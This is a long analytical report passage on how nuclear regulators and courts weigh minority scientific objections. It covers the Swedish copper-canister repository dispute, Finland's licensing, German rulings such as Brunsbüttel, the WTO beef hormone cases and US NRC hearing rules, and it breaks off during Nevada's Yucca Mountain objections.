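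### A dissenter inside SSM

SSM's advice to the court had looked unanimous until October 2017, when the magazine *Sveriges Natur* reported on a leaked internal memorandum during the court's hearings. Björn Dverstorp, who was responsible at SSM for assessing the repository's long-term safety, wrote the memorandum, which is dated 13 June 2016. The fullest account in English comes from WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

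Dverstorp was commenting on a draft of SSM's own review. The memorandum warned that at worst, canisters might fail within 300 years of burial because of slow deformation of the copper (creep), stress corrosion or hydrogen embrittlement. Dverstorp wanted SSM to demand more tests and evidence from SKB before it approved anything. The memorandum argued that SSM should not assume that a better canister design would solve the problems later: "That is something that SKB should have to demonstrate."

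SSM nevertheless recommended approval, and the documents it sent to the court did not mention Dverstorp's concerns. According to WISE, nobody consulted Dverstorp, who did not know when or why colleagues had rejected the advice. SSM's communications director had told an interviewer that everyone involved in a review could record a dissenting opinion, "But no one had any." When the memorandum became public, SSM answered that it believed SKB could solve the problems later.

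MKG also reports that SSM's main corrosion expert had not wanted to say yes, and that there appeared to be many dissenters, but it names none of them. WISE and MKG both campaigned against the project, and WISE chose which of SSM's replies to quote, so the claim that SSM suppressed the dissent rests on one side's account. The memorandum's date and main argument are better supported, because WISE identifies the document and quotes from it.

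The 300-year figure was a worst case, and under the staged licence SSM could reasonably think that SKB would have time to rule it out before burying any fuel. SSM should still have recorded the disagreement among its staff. Its specialist responsible for long-term safety thought that the evidence had to come first, and the court took the same position 19 months later. The government and the court needed to know about the disagreement and should not have had to learn of it from a leak. MKG suggests that dissent within SSM may have influenced the judges, but nothing in the court's summary confirms this.

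### Four reviews of SKB's answer

SKB submitted its answer to the five issues in April 2019. It concluded that most of the processes were unlikely or too minor to matter. The exception was uneven corrosion in the few holes where a lot of sulphide might reach the copper. SKB calculated the consequences and found that they did not change the conclusions of its 2011 safety case.

SSM commissioned four outside reviews of this supplement and published them together. One came from two of the project's best-known critics, Peter Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf of KTH. Paying objectors to examine the developer's reply, and publishing the result in full, is unusual and valuable. However, all four teams had already been involved with the subject. The KTH team was assessing a reply to its own objections, and the other three had advised SSM on the original application.

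Szakálos and Leygraf (2019), in *Review of SKB:s Supplementary Information on copper canister integrity issues*, concluded that SKB had not resolved any of the five issues. They thought the sauna effect would be severe at Forsmark because the rock there is unusually dry. The tunnels could take thousands of years to fill with water, and until then vapour would escape from the hot holes into the cooler tunnels above. They called it realistic to assume that 40 per cent of the canisters would collapse within 100 to 200 years of closure and the rest within 1,000.

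Part of their evidence came from copper that had spent seven years in a heated test repository at Äspö. Hultquist and Canadian colleagues found hydrogen through the full 50 millimetres of the metal, and hydroxide to a depth of 1.36 millimetres. Szakálos and Leygraf inferred that hydroxide would get through the whole shell within a few hundred years, which follows only if it advances at a constant speed. If it slows down with depth, as diffusion normally does, the same measurement implies about 9,500 years. That is still far too short for SKB's safety case, but the predicted time of collapse depends heavily on the method of extrapolation. The presence of hydroxide between the metal's grains is also far from proof that a canister has failed.

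John Scully, a corrosion scientist at the University of Virginia, and Timothy Hicks of the consultancy Galson Sciences mostly supported SKB. They accepted that pure water would corrode the canister by at most one millimetre in a million years, and thought that question needed no further research. They found it reasonable to treat the sauna effect as insignificant, because vapour should condense in the clay close to the canister. But they wanted SKB to explain why chloride had built up near a heater in a Swiss field experiment, and to confirm that sulphide would not do the same. They also thought questions about shallow pitting remained unresolved.

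Scully and Hicks partly supported the objectors on cracking. Most of the experiments SKB relied on had stretched a copper bar slowly until it broke. Such a test ends long before a crack that needs decades to form could appear, so a negative result is weak evidence against slow cracking. Scully and Hicks recommended long experiments on copper that already contains a sharp crack, and more research on a mechanism in which corrosion creates tiny gaps in the metal's crystal structure and hydrogen helps them grow into cracks. However, laboratories had seen cracks only when sulphide reached the copper about 10,000 times faster than it should in a repository with intact clay.

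The other two reviews dealt with consequences. Osvaldo Pensado and Stuart Stothoff of the Southwest Research Institute in Texas built their own model of sulphide corrosion. They assumed that flowing water reached the copper from the start, as if the clay gave no protection, and allowed for uneven corrosion. The expected number of failed canisters after a million years was 0.17 with one model of the groundwater and 0.86 with another. These figures depend on low groundwater flow and on sulphide concentrations staying close to those measured at Forsmark. They also exclude cracking, because Pensado and Stothoff left most of the materials science to the other teams.

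Russell Walke and Rebecca Newson of the British consultancy Quintessa examined how SKB converted leaked radioactivity into doses to people. They found that SKB had corrected omissions in its earlier work, but they had doubts about a new calculation in which every canister leaks.

SSM told the government in 2019 that SKB had investigated and answered the court's questions satisfactorily, as World Nuclear News' *Swedish regulator maintains positive repository assessment* reports. Except for the KTH team, SSM's reviewers supported that verdict on oxygen-free water and radiation. They gave it weaker support on cracking, where Scully and Hicks had explained why the existing tests could not settle the matter. SSM's verdict is easier to defend if "satisfactorily" means "well enough for this stage", but the court had refused to apply that standard.

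### What if every canister failed?

SSM could also point to a bounding calculation from 2014, in which one of its consultants assumed that all 6,000 canisters had already failed when the repository closed, leaving only the clay and rock to hold back the radioactivity. Strömberg and colleagues report that the dose to a representative person in the most exposed group peaked at around 1 millisievert a year, close to natural background radiation. SKB's own version of the calculation gave a similar result.

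A dose near natural background sounds reassuring, but the licence depends on the risk criterion of one in a million a year. To compare the two, SSM's rules use a conversion factor from the International Commission on Radiological Protection's 1990 recommendations, which is a 7.3 per cent chance of harm per sievert. The limit then corresponds to a dose of

10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.073 ≈ 0.000014 sieverts, or 0.014 millisieverts a year

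and the calculated peak corresponds to a risk of

0.001 × 0.073 = 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year

or about one in 14,000. That is 73 times the limit.

The dispute therefore still mattered, because the repository would break SSM's rules by a wide margin if every canister failed at closure. SKB still had to show that the canisters would last. But the calculation also showed that, on these assumptions, the worst outcome is an added dose comparable to what people already receive from nature. A government deciding how much to spend on further certainty should know that, even though such a dose does not satisfy the criterion.

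These figures can also be used to estimate how confident a licensing body would need to be that SKB is right. Suppose the risk is negligible if SKB is right and 73 times the limit if the critics are. The average risk, weighted by how likely each side is to be right, stays below the limit only if the critics' chance is less than about 1.4 per cent. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the critics expected failures over several centuries, and Strömberg and colleagues report that the peak dose falls as failures spread out.

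The calculation may be too favourable to SKB in one respect, because it removes the copper barrier but assumes that the clay still works. Szakálos and Leygraf argued that the slow filling of the Forsmark tunnels would ruin both. If they are right, the calculation does not set an upper limit on the consequences.

In its 2019 supplement, SKB argued that the repository could meet the risk limit even if every canister were defective. SKB assumed that each canister starts with a hole 4 millimetres wide, which grows to 10 centimetres after 10,000 years. The calculated dose stayed below the limit, though within a factor of about five of it. But SKB had also changed the original application's model of how radioactive substances move through soil, water and food, and Pensado and Stothoff found that the claim held only with the new model. For two important substances, selenium-79 and iodine-129, the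 changes cut the calculated dose by a factor of a hundred or more. Walke and Newson noted that these reductions did not come mainly from new measurements at the site. SKB's claim is therefore weak support for a licence, though the new model may be better than the old one.

### From approval to construction

The government could not simply adopt SSM's opinion, because new evidence kept appearing. In autumn 2021 it consulted SSM and the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste again, asking about the results of the 20-year copper test at Äspö and two new studies, one of which was the KTH paper on hydrogen and cracking.

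The other was a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland about the canister's cast-iron insert. Iron rods that had been bent or stretched and then aged became harder, which might leave the insert less able to withstand a second deformation. SSM replied that the insert should not deform permanently under normal loads. The effect would matter only if two large earthquakes damaged the same canister, and Strömberg and colleagues estimated that such earthquakes close to the site are usually about one compliance period apart. SSM still thought the question worth further study but told the government that neither paper changed its assessment.

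SKB's chief executive complained that the government was sending out old questions after SSM, its expert authority, had already said yes. The complaint was partly justified, since SSM considered the evidence sufficient for a decision. But the government had received conflicting advice from SSM and the court in 2018, and the court had not withdrawn its advice.

The government approved the repository in January 2022. It relied chiefly on SSM to judge whether SKB had filled the gap the court found, although SSM had never thought SKB needed to fill it before approval. SSM did the work thoroughly and in public, but a second opinion from the court would have been more convincing.

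The case then returned to the court, which had to issue a permit and could decide only its conditions. The court granted the permit in October 2024. MKG appealed and asked for further safety checks, again citing the research at KTH. The appeal did not stop SKB from starting work at Forsmark in January 2025. In June, SKB signed an agreement with the construction company Implenia for the tunnels down to 500 metres and the first parts of the repository.

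SKB must still update its safety case as the project proceeds, so SSM can return to the open questions about cracking. SSM's ability to act on the answers matters as much as the reviews. In 2018 Nacka District Court pointed out that SSM had no right to apply to have a permit under the Environmental Code changed or withdrawn. The court recommended that the government consider giving SSM at least the right to seek a re-examination, because burying the canisters and sealing the repository would take about 70 years.

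### The same canister in Finland

Finland chose the same concept for a repository on the island of Olkiluoto, developed by Posiva, SKB's counterpart. The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) reviews the safety case, and the government cannot license the facility without STUK's approval. Finland held no court hearing like the one in Nacka, where the developer's experts and their critics appeared before the same judges.

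STUK published its assessment for the construction licence in November 2015 (STUK, 2015), and the government granted the licence the same month. Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021. STUK started its review in May 2022 and announced its conclusion on 4 August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK found that the safety requirements were met and saw no obstacle to the licence.

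STUK proposed conditions that kept the long-term safety case open to revision. Under these conditions, Posiva would carry out its first periodic safety assessment within ten years of receiving the licence and update the long-term safety case once the disposal system is in operation, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Since 2000, STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project. The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, as Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced. It is the first operating licence anywhere for a spent nuclear fuel repository.

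Finland's regulator, STUK, reviewed a different site and did its own work, but Posiva and SKB use the same canister concept and publish some of their research jointly, so an error in the shared corrosion science could mislead both countries. Finland's decision therefore should not count as a second, independent verdict that the copper will last. It is better evidence about procedure. A capable regulator can examine a contested safety case for years without a public contest between experts, but outsiders then find it harder to see which objections it considered and why it rejected them.

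At a 2021 webinar, Posiva's development manager said that Finland did not have the same political debate about the repository as Sweden. Finland may have lacked a prominent dispute because fewer people were pressing the objections, so the lack of one does not show that STUK's procedure resolved them better.

### How much delay did the objections cause?

The Swedish government approved SKB's application almost 11 years after it was submitted, and the court granted the permit nearly three years after that. The objections to copper account for only part of that time.

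| Period | Main activity | Role of the canister objections |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 to January 2018 | SSM and the court review the application | Part of a much wider review |
| January 2018 to autumn 2019 | SKB writes its supplement and SSM reviews it | Main cause, about 20 months |
| Autumn 2019 to January 2022 | The government considers the case | One cause among several |
| January 2022 to October 2024 | The court prepares the permit and its conditions | A required step in any case |

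In the first period, the court's hearings did not obviously cause a delay, because SSM finished its own review on the same day as the court. The objections added to SSM's work, but SSM also had to assess the rock, the clay, the groundwater and the operation of the plant.

The clearest drawback of the court's demand was the 20-month delay after January 2018. SKB said it had always planned to produce the material on the canister for the next version of its safety case, and was now doing so sooner. The demand therefore brought the research forward and made the government's decision wait for it. In 2021 SKB estimated that delay cost between 900 million and 1 billion kronor a year. At that rate, 20 months cost about 1.5 to 1.7 billion kronor, or 175 to 195 million dollars, though SKB was pressing for a decision when it gave the estimate. The canister did not change, but Sweden got a new analysis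 of uneven corrosion, four published reviews and a clear account of what the tests for cracking could not detect.

It is harder to say how much of the next two years was spent on the canister. Östhammar, the municipality where Forsmark lies, could veto the repository and did not consent until October 2020. The government returned to the canister in 2021, but it also had to deal with long-term responsibility for the repository and a dispute over storage space for spent fuel.

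Finland's project also ran late, although no court held a hearing on the copper. The ministry first asked for STUK's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to the end of June 2026. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* quotes STUK's reasons, which were gaps in Posiva's documents, changes to the plant, and uncertainties in the safety case whose effect on long-term safety still needed analysis. The extensions totalled 30 months, longer than SKB and SSM spent on the court's five issues.

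## Legal tests for a minority view: German nuclear licences and the beef hormone dispute

The court in Nacka compared the doubts of SKB's critics with the uncertainties that SKB had already counted. German nuclear law goes further and requires the licensing body itself to examine defensible minority views before it grants a licence. World Trade Organization (WTO) law allows a member government to rely on a scientific minority, but the government must defend that choice before an international tribunal. Under both sets of rules, judges are supposed to review the decision without deciding which scientists are right.

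### The German duty to consider minority science

Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows a reactor to be licensed only if the developer takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". This wording is from the English translation of *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A lower court doubted that such vague wording was an adequate basis for licensing a new and more hazardous kind of reactor.

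The Constitutional Court upheld the sentence and treated its vagueness as an advantage, because a statute that listed particular safety measures would soon be out of date, while a reference to existing knowledge keeps pace with the science. If the latest science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authority has to refuse the licence. However, the court did not require absolute safety. It held that people have to accept a residual risk of harm so improbable that, by the standards of practical reason, nobody needs to take it into account.

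That left open what an authority should do when scientists disagree about what the existing knowledge is. The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, answered this in December 1985, in a case about a reactor planned at Wyhl on the upper Rhine. In 1977 a court in Freiburg had annulled the first permit because the design had no shield against a bursting pressure vessel, in effect taking a side in an engineering dispute. An appeal court restored the permit, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld that decision.

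Under its judgment, the authority must take all defensible scientific findings into account, not just the prevailing opinion. These include theoretical work that engineering experience has not yet confirmed. The authority must also cover any remaining doubt with cautious assumptions. The courts' task is to check whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science at the time. They may not replace the authority's view of a scientific dispute with their own, a point repeated in IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court filing against another reactor.

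This arrangement suits minority objectors fairly well. They only have to show that the authority never looked at an unpopular theory properly. They do not have to persuade judges that the theory is correct, which few judges could assess.

### The waste store at Brunsbüttel

In November 2003 Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a store for spent fuel next to the Brunsbüttel nuclear power plant. The licence allowed up to 80 casks to be kept for 40 years in a concrete hall with walls 1.2 metres thick. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued in February 2004. He argued that terrorists might crash an airliner into the hall or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks, and that the office had underestimated how much radioactivity would escape.

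The neighbour first lost in the higher administrative court in Schleswig, which held in 2007 that protection against terrorism serves the public as a whole, so a single neighbour cannot sue over it. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision and sent the case back (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). It ruled that a neighbour can demand protection if he describes a course of events that reveals a gap in the safety arrangements, is too probable to count as residual risk, and could cause more harm than the law permits. The neighbour's two scenarios were serious candidates, since the interior ministry itself thought a deliberate crash unlikely but would not rule it out.

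In June 2013 the Schleswig court, the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), annulled the licence because the office had left four things out of its investigation.

The first was the Airbus A380, then the largest airliner under development. The office had studied crashes by aircraft already in service. But Lufthansa had ordered 15 A380s by December 2001, so the office could have foreseen that the A380 would be flying for most of the 40 years. The office replied that it had lacked reliable design data. The neighbour then produced magazines from 2003 that gave the aircraft's weight, fuel capacity and tank positions. The office's technical consultants had not asked the manufacturer for data until 2005.

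The office had also left out the worst fires. Its consultants estimated how much kerosene might enter the hall, then based the fire calculation on an amount that one crash in five would exceed. Their expert said they had wanted to avoid adding one cautious assumption to another. The court found no technical reason for ignoring the worst fifth of cases, and noted that the rules for calculating nuclear accidents cover 95 per cent of cases.

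The third gap concerned the risk criterion. The office had checked that people nearby would receive less than 100 millisieverts in seven days, the guideline for evacuation. It had not checked the guidelines for longer-term relocation, 30 millisieverts in a month and 100 in a year. These cover radiation from contaminated ground, so a release can exceed them even if it stays below the evacuation guideline.

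Finally, the office had relied on firing tests from 1992. By 2003, several armies had weapons that penetrated thicker armour and were quicker to reload, and the court thought terrorists might obtain them during the life of the licence.

The court did not find that the store was dangerous. Once it had identified a gap in the office's work, it could not fill the gap with its own research or ask whether the office would have granted the licence anyway, because either step would have meant taking over the office's responsibility for the risk. It had to annul the licence unless the missing work was obviously irrelevant. If nobody could establish an important fact, that counted against the office.

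The office could have saved the licence by doing the missing work during the lawsuit and issuing a formal supplementary decision. It tried this for the A380 on the second day of the final hearing, when it added a 2010 study to the licence and put the resulting dose at the nearest homes at 0.0014 millisieverts, about 70,000 times lower than the evacuation guideline. But the study was secret, and the judges received only a short note of its results. They also doubted the method, because the consultants had inferred the effects from calculations for smaller aircraft and from two other stores. They left the question open because the other three gaps were enough to annul the licence.

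### What makes a view defensible

The judgments contain no checklist for telling a defensible view from an indefensible one, but the objections that failed at Brunsbüttel give some idea of how judges do it.

The neighbour's experts argued that spilled kerosene might burn more slowly than the office assumed, at a depth of one millimetre a minute instead of two, and that the longer fire might destroy the seals of the casks. The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht traced the lower figure to an Austrian report, which had taken it from a 1978 East German handbook of fire formulas without explaining how. The office's figure came from a recognised simulation program that allowed for the oxygen in the hall. Its experts also answered that slower fires are cooler and would not endanger the seals.

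The objection about weapons fared better. The physicist who advised the neighbour had listed the performance of newer weapons, the office did not dispute her figures, and the judges could check them in public sources. She also explained that the difference mattered because a more powerful charge puts more energy into the cask and may turn more of the fuel to dust. The office's own expert described much the same process at the hearing.

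In both disputes the judges considered where a claim came from, whether it applied to the case before them and whether the other side could answer it, not how many experts held it. The neighbour in the German case relied on one physicist and a small consultancy, yet won on points where a federal agency and its much larger consulting firms had left something out.

In a parallel case about a storage facility at the Unterweser power plant, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012) that judges should first discuss an objection with the parties, and that they need expert evidence only if the objection makes the authority's assumptions look refutable. But the court also warned against asking objectors for too much detail, because the authority often keeps the relevant studies secret in security cases. An objector cannot be expected to find a precise fault in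 a heavily redacted document.

This approach works well when a lay judge can see the fault, such as a figure with no derivation or an aircraft missing from a list. It is less reliable for a carefully argued theory that is wrong, or for a correct one that only a few specialists can follow. The Constitutional Court faced this problem when it considered a complaint about a particle collider. The argument in Brunsbüttel was mostly about which dangers the office should have studied, and nobody defended an unorthodox theory of physics. The case is therefore good evidence that courts will enforce the duty to investigate, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a sound minority theory.

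### Can an authority ever finish?

The most serious criticism of the German rule is that an authority can always investigate more. A determined opponent can usually think of another aircraft, weapon or weather pattern, and one relevant omission is enough to annul a licence even if the missing study would not have changed the outcome. At Brunsbüttel, a court annulled the licence almost ten years after the office had granted it, although the office's estimates for two of the gaps were far below the guidelines.

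The demand for cautious assumptions makes this worse, because the caution compounds when several assumptions are combined. Suppose a disaster requires four independent factors to turn out badly, and the authority sets each at a level that the actual value would exceed only one time in 20. The actual values would exceed all four levels at once only one time in 160,000 (20 × 20 × 20 × 20). The consultants who settled for four crashes out of five were trying to avoid this effect, but they made the mistake of choosing the figure without a reason they could defend. The court did allow authorities to leave out a combination of unfavourable factors if they could show that it was practically impossible.

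An authority may also ignore residual risks and purely academic questions, and an objection has to be specific enough to cast doubt on the authority's assumptions. For the A380, the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht would have accepted a rough estimate based on the design data available in 2003. Such a bounding calculation would have taken very little work compared with nine years in court. The duty to consider dissent is therefore manageable if the authority makes these estimates early and writes them down, rather than defending an omission for years and only then doing the work.

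Annulling the licence is harder to defend than the duty the court enforced. The annulment became final in January 2015, when the Federal Administrative Court refused leave to appeal. Nine casks were already in the hall in 2013 and there was nowhere else to put them, so the state's nuclear regulator ordered that they stay without a licence while the operator applied for a new one. The reactor's remaining fuel later went into the same hall. The ruling showed that the office's investigation was inadequate, but it could not remove the risk. An order to complete the missing studies by a fixed date, with the licence suspended for new casks, would have put more direct pressure on the office. In 2021 parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to confirm that the authorities, and not the courts, are responsible for assessing such attacks.

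### Beef hormones and the permission to rely on a minority

The WTO rule comes from a dispute over beef hormones. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, banned the use of six hormones to make cattle grow faster and the import of meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, complained to the WTO. They were in the position of a developer, and the EC was in the position of a licensing body that had refused permission.

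WTO members may choose how much health protection they want, but they must base their measures on an assessment of the risk. A panel of three ruled against the EC in August 1997. It pointed out that the studies the EC had submitted on five of the hormones had found them safe if farmers used them properly. The EC had submitted almost nothing on the sixth, melengestrol acetate (MGA).

The EC appealed, and in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a risk assessment can report both the mainstream view and the views of scientists who disagree. Governments usually follow the mainstream, but the Appellate Body held that they may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". This is easiest to justify when the danger is life-threatening and imminent. In every case there must be a rational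 relationship between the assessment and the measure, which means that the science must reasonably support what the government does.

The Appellate Body also ruled that cautious governments do not have to show that a risk exceeds some minimum size, and that they can use an assessment made by another country or an international organisation. They can also count risks that do not show up in a laboratory, such as farmers giving cattle too much of a hormone and inspectors failing to notice. The panel had excluded such misuse as a matter of risk management. The Appellate Body answered that the treaty does not contain that term, and that the relevant risk is the one people face in the real world.

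Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone. The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this permanent uncertainty is not a risk a government can base a ban on. The German idea of residual risk makes a similar distinction.

### One cancer in a million women

The EC still lost, and how one expert's estimate was treated shows why. Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, said at a meeting in February 1997 that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. He attributed perhaps several thousand of these cases to oestrogens from all outside sources, including eggs, meat and plants. He estimated that one of the 110,000 would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen in the prescribed way.

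The panel dismissed this as a statistical range of zero to one in a million, not a scientifically identified risk. The Appellate Body took the figure more seriously, noting that the European Union had 371 million inhabitants, so up to 371 people might get cancer if the estimate was realistic. Since Lucier was speaking of women, about 190 would be more accurate. The risk to any individual would be tiny, because one in a million over a lifetime of 80 years is an eightieth of the risk that SSM's limit allows for a person in the most exposed group near a Swedish repository.

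The WTO Appellate Body held that Lucier's single divergent opinion was not enough to overturn the studies the EC itself had submitted, which had examined hormone residues in meat from treated cattle and reached the opposite conclusion. Its reason was that neither Lucier nor anyone under his supervision had done such research, not that his estimate was small or that he was alone.

Other evidence failed for the same reason. The EC relied heavily on reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which found that hormones of this kind can cause cancer but did not examine the small amounts left in meat. The EC also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body was willing to consider this, but the EC had never assessed how often misuse occurred or how much harm would follow.

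The requirement for specific research is reasonable, because almost anything causes harm at some dose and a government that could ban a product for a general hazard could ban nearly everything. But it is fair only if somebody can do the research. No survey of patients could have confirmed Lucier's figure. If researchers compared a million women who ate the meat with a million who did not, they would expect one extra case among roughly 110,000, while chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by more than 400. The evidence has to come from residue measurements and laboratory work on the effects of such doses, which is slower and leaves more room for argument.

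Access to data was also a problem for the hormone MGA. The EC argued that MGA imitates progesterone, so the cancer evidence on progesterone should apply to it. The Appellate Body replied that the EC had produced no study showing how similar the two are or what MGA residues do to people. The United States and Canada had assessments of MGA but refused to submit them because they were confidential. The EC lost on MGA partly for lack of evidence, while its opponents were withholding some. A German court would probably have been less forgiving of the withheld data, since it counts unproven facts against the authority that defends the product's licence.

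### What the 2008 ruling changed

The EC kept its ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed punitive tariffs on European goods. The EC commissioned 17 studies to fill the gap the Appellate Body had found. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol, permanent and the bans on the other five provisional. It then argued that it had complied with the ruling and that the tariffs should end. A new panel rejected the EC's science, but in October 2008 the Appellate Body overturned that decision in *United States — Continued Suspension*.

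The 2008 ruling made the words "qualified and respected sources" more precise. A minority view does not need broad support, but the methods behind it must be rigorous enough for the relevant scientific community to regard the work as legitimate science. Scientists can accept that a study was done properly and still think its conclusion is wrong. Good credentials are no longer enough if the methods are poor. The reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion must also be coherent, and the conclusion must support the measure.

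The Appellate Body also corrected the way panels use experts. The second panel had consulted several scientists and, in effect, asked whether most of them, or those with the best arguments, agreed with the EC. By doing so, the panel made its own risk assessment. The Appellate Body said that a panel should ask its experts whether the government's science is respectable and its reasoning sound, not what they would have concluded themselves. Otherwise the permission to rely on a minority view would be worthless, because most experts by definition disagree with such a view.

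Two of the panel's experts had worked on the international committee that earlier judged the hormones safe. The EC's new assessment disagreed with that committee, so the panel was asking them to evaluate criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body held that appointing them had denied the EC a fair hearing. This standard is hard to meet in a small field, where the people who know most about a safety question have usually taken a position on it. A tribunal could hear scientists with known positions as witnesses, much as SSM did when it commissioned a review from the KTH critics, and choose others as its neutral advisers.

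The EC also won a point about provisional measures, which WTO members can adopt when there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment. The panel had thought that, once an international standard existed, only a critical mass of new evidence could make the old evidence insufficient. The Appellate Body found this too strict. It said new research is enough if it casts real doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows an adequate assessment, even if it doesn't overturn the accepted view.

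The WTO never decided whether the EC's new studies justified the ban. The panel had based its findings on experts it should not have appointed, so the Appellate Body could not settle the matter itself. In 2009 the EC and the United States agreed on a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the ban remained.

### Protectionism and the difference between the two rules

Governments and licensing bodies can abuse permission to rely on a minority scientific view. A government that wants to shield its farmers from competition can nearly always find a qualified scientist who distrusts the foreign product. A licensing body that dislikes an industry can nearly always find one to give it a respectable reason for refusal. If a good university post were enough to make a scientist "qualified", the permission would allow almost any ban.

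Under a separate test in trade law, a government breaks the rules if it protects people to very different degrees in comparable situations, the difference is arbitrary, and the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The WTO Appellate Body treated an arbitrary difference as a warning sign that the third condition was met, but not as proof. The EC's rules did differ arbitrarily, because they banned the hormones but allowed farmers to feed piglets carbadox, a growth promoter that can itself cause cancer. The panel concluded that the EC was protecting its beef producers. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 1998 because the ban also applied to European farmers and had followed real public alarm about hormones in meat.

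That outcome seems right, although it shows how hard it is to prove a hidden motive. Public alarm and farmers' interests favoured the same policy, and no tribunal could say how much each had contributed. Requiring rigorous and specific research is a better safeguard, because it limits what a government can do whatever its motives. A protectionist government that can produce a sound study of the actual product has at least identified a possible danger.

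The German duty protects people from a licensing body that approves something because it never examined an awkward objection. The WTO permission protects a cautious government when most scientists would not support its refusal. It does not help an objector whose own government is not interested, because WTO rules do not require a member to consider a minority view before it allows a product.

The copper dispute shows how the two rules differ. Under the German rule, SSM would have had to examine the KTH group's evidence on cracking and cover the remaining doubt with cautious assumptions, but it could then have recommended the licence. Under the WTO rule, the Swedish government could have refused the licence because of that evidence if the experiments were sound and applied to conditions at Forsmark. Their relevance to Forsmark would have been difficult to show, since the KTH team had used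 far more sulphide than the groundwater there contains. Lucier's estimate failed on a similar point. A licensing body needs a lower threshold for investigating an objection than for refusing a licence because of it, since an objection that is too general to justify a refusal can still be good enough to require an investigation.

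## United States nuclear licensing: hearings for outsiders and a dissent process for staff

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and nuclear waste repositories in the United States, has separate procedures for dissent from outsiders and from its own staff. Outsiders can demand a hearing before a licensing board, a panel of judges with legal and technical expertise who work independently of the staff reviewing the application. Employees who disagree with the agency can file a formal dissent, which managers must answer in writing.

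### How an objection becomes a contention

Under the NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, any person "whose interest may be affected" by a licence can request a hearing. The request must specify the disputes they want the board to hear, which the NRC calls contentions. The NRC grants the request if the person has standing and offers at least one admissible contention.

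Standing requires a personal stake in the outcome. For a new reactor, the NRC normally presumes that people who live within 50 miles have one. A corrosion chemist at a distant university has no such stake, so an expert objector usually needs a sponsor, such as a state, a county or a local campaign group. The sponsor files the contention and calls the expert as a witness.

A contention must meet six requirements in paragraph (f)(1) of the same rule to be admitted in an ordinary licensing case.

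| Requirement | What it filters out |
|---|---|
| (i) A specific statement of the issue of law or fact | General alarm, such as "the reactor is unsafe" |
| (ii) A brief explanation of the basis | Assertions without a reason |
| (iii) An issue within the scope of the proceeding | Objections to nuclear power in general, or to something this licence does not decide |
| (iv) An issue material to a finding the NRC must make | Mistakes that could not affect the decision |
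| (v) Supporting facts or expert opinions, with references | Speculation, and promises to find evidence later |
| (vi) A genuine dispute with the developer, citing the disputed parts of the application or what it leaves out | Complaints from people who have not read the application, or which it already answers |

Another NRC rule bars petitioners from challenging the regulations unless the Commission grants a waiver. An objector can argue that a repository will exceed the dose limit, but not that the limit is too high. The rule keeps most disputes about values out of the hearing.

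For a minority objection, the requirements for supporting evidence and a genuine dispute matter most. Experts must explain their reasoning, because boards reject a bare statement that a calculation is wrong, whatever the expert's credentials. But the board does not decide at this stage who is right, and the petitioner does not have to show that other experts agree. An undercutting challenge is enough, since a petitioner can identify something the application should contain but does not. Once the board admits a contention, the developer has the burden of proof on it.

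The NRC tightened the test for contentions in 1989, after boards had spent time on some that were based on little more than speculation. The stricter test favours well-prepared objectors. A petitioner normally has 60 days to read an application that may run to thousands of pages, find the weak passages, and get a specialist to explain in writing what is wrong with them.

### Nevada's objections to Yucca Mountain

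Nevada had far longer to prepare than most petitioners. In 1987, Congress made Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 150 kilometres from Las Vegas, the only candidate site for a national waste repository. The Department of Energy (DOE) did not apply to build there until June 2008, and the state had opposed the project throughout.

The repository would lie above the water table, so air would always reach the waste packages, making copper a poor choice. DOE instead chose an outer shell of Alloy 22, a mixture of nickel, chromium and molybdenum that a very thin oxide film protects from corrosion. Titanium drip shields above the packages would keep off dripping water and falling rock.

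Nevada's experts argued that the oxide film could break down in places. Water that drips onto a hot package evaporates and leaves salts behind, and hot, concentrated brine can attack Alloy 22 in pits and crevices much faster than it corrodes the whole surface. DOE answered that the drip shields would keep water away while the packages were hot. By the time the titanium shields failed, hundreds of thousands of years later, the packages would have cooled. The safety of the Alloy 22 therefore depended heavily on the drip shields.

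DOE planned to install the shields just before it closed the repository, about a century after the first waste arrived. In one of its contentions, Nevada objected that the NRC could not count on a barrier that nobody would install for 100 years. If installation then proved impractical, or a future government declined to pay for it, the waste would already be underground without the barrier.

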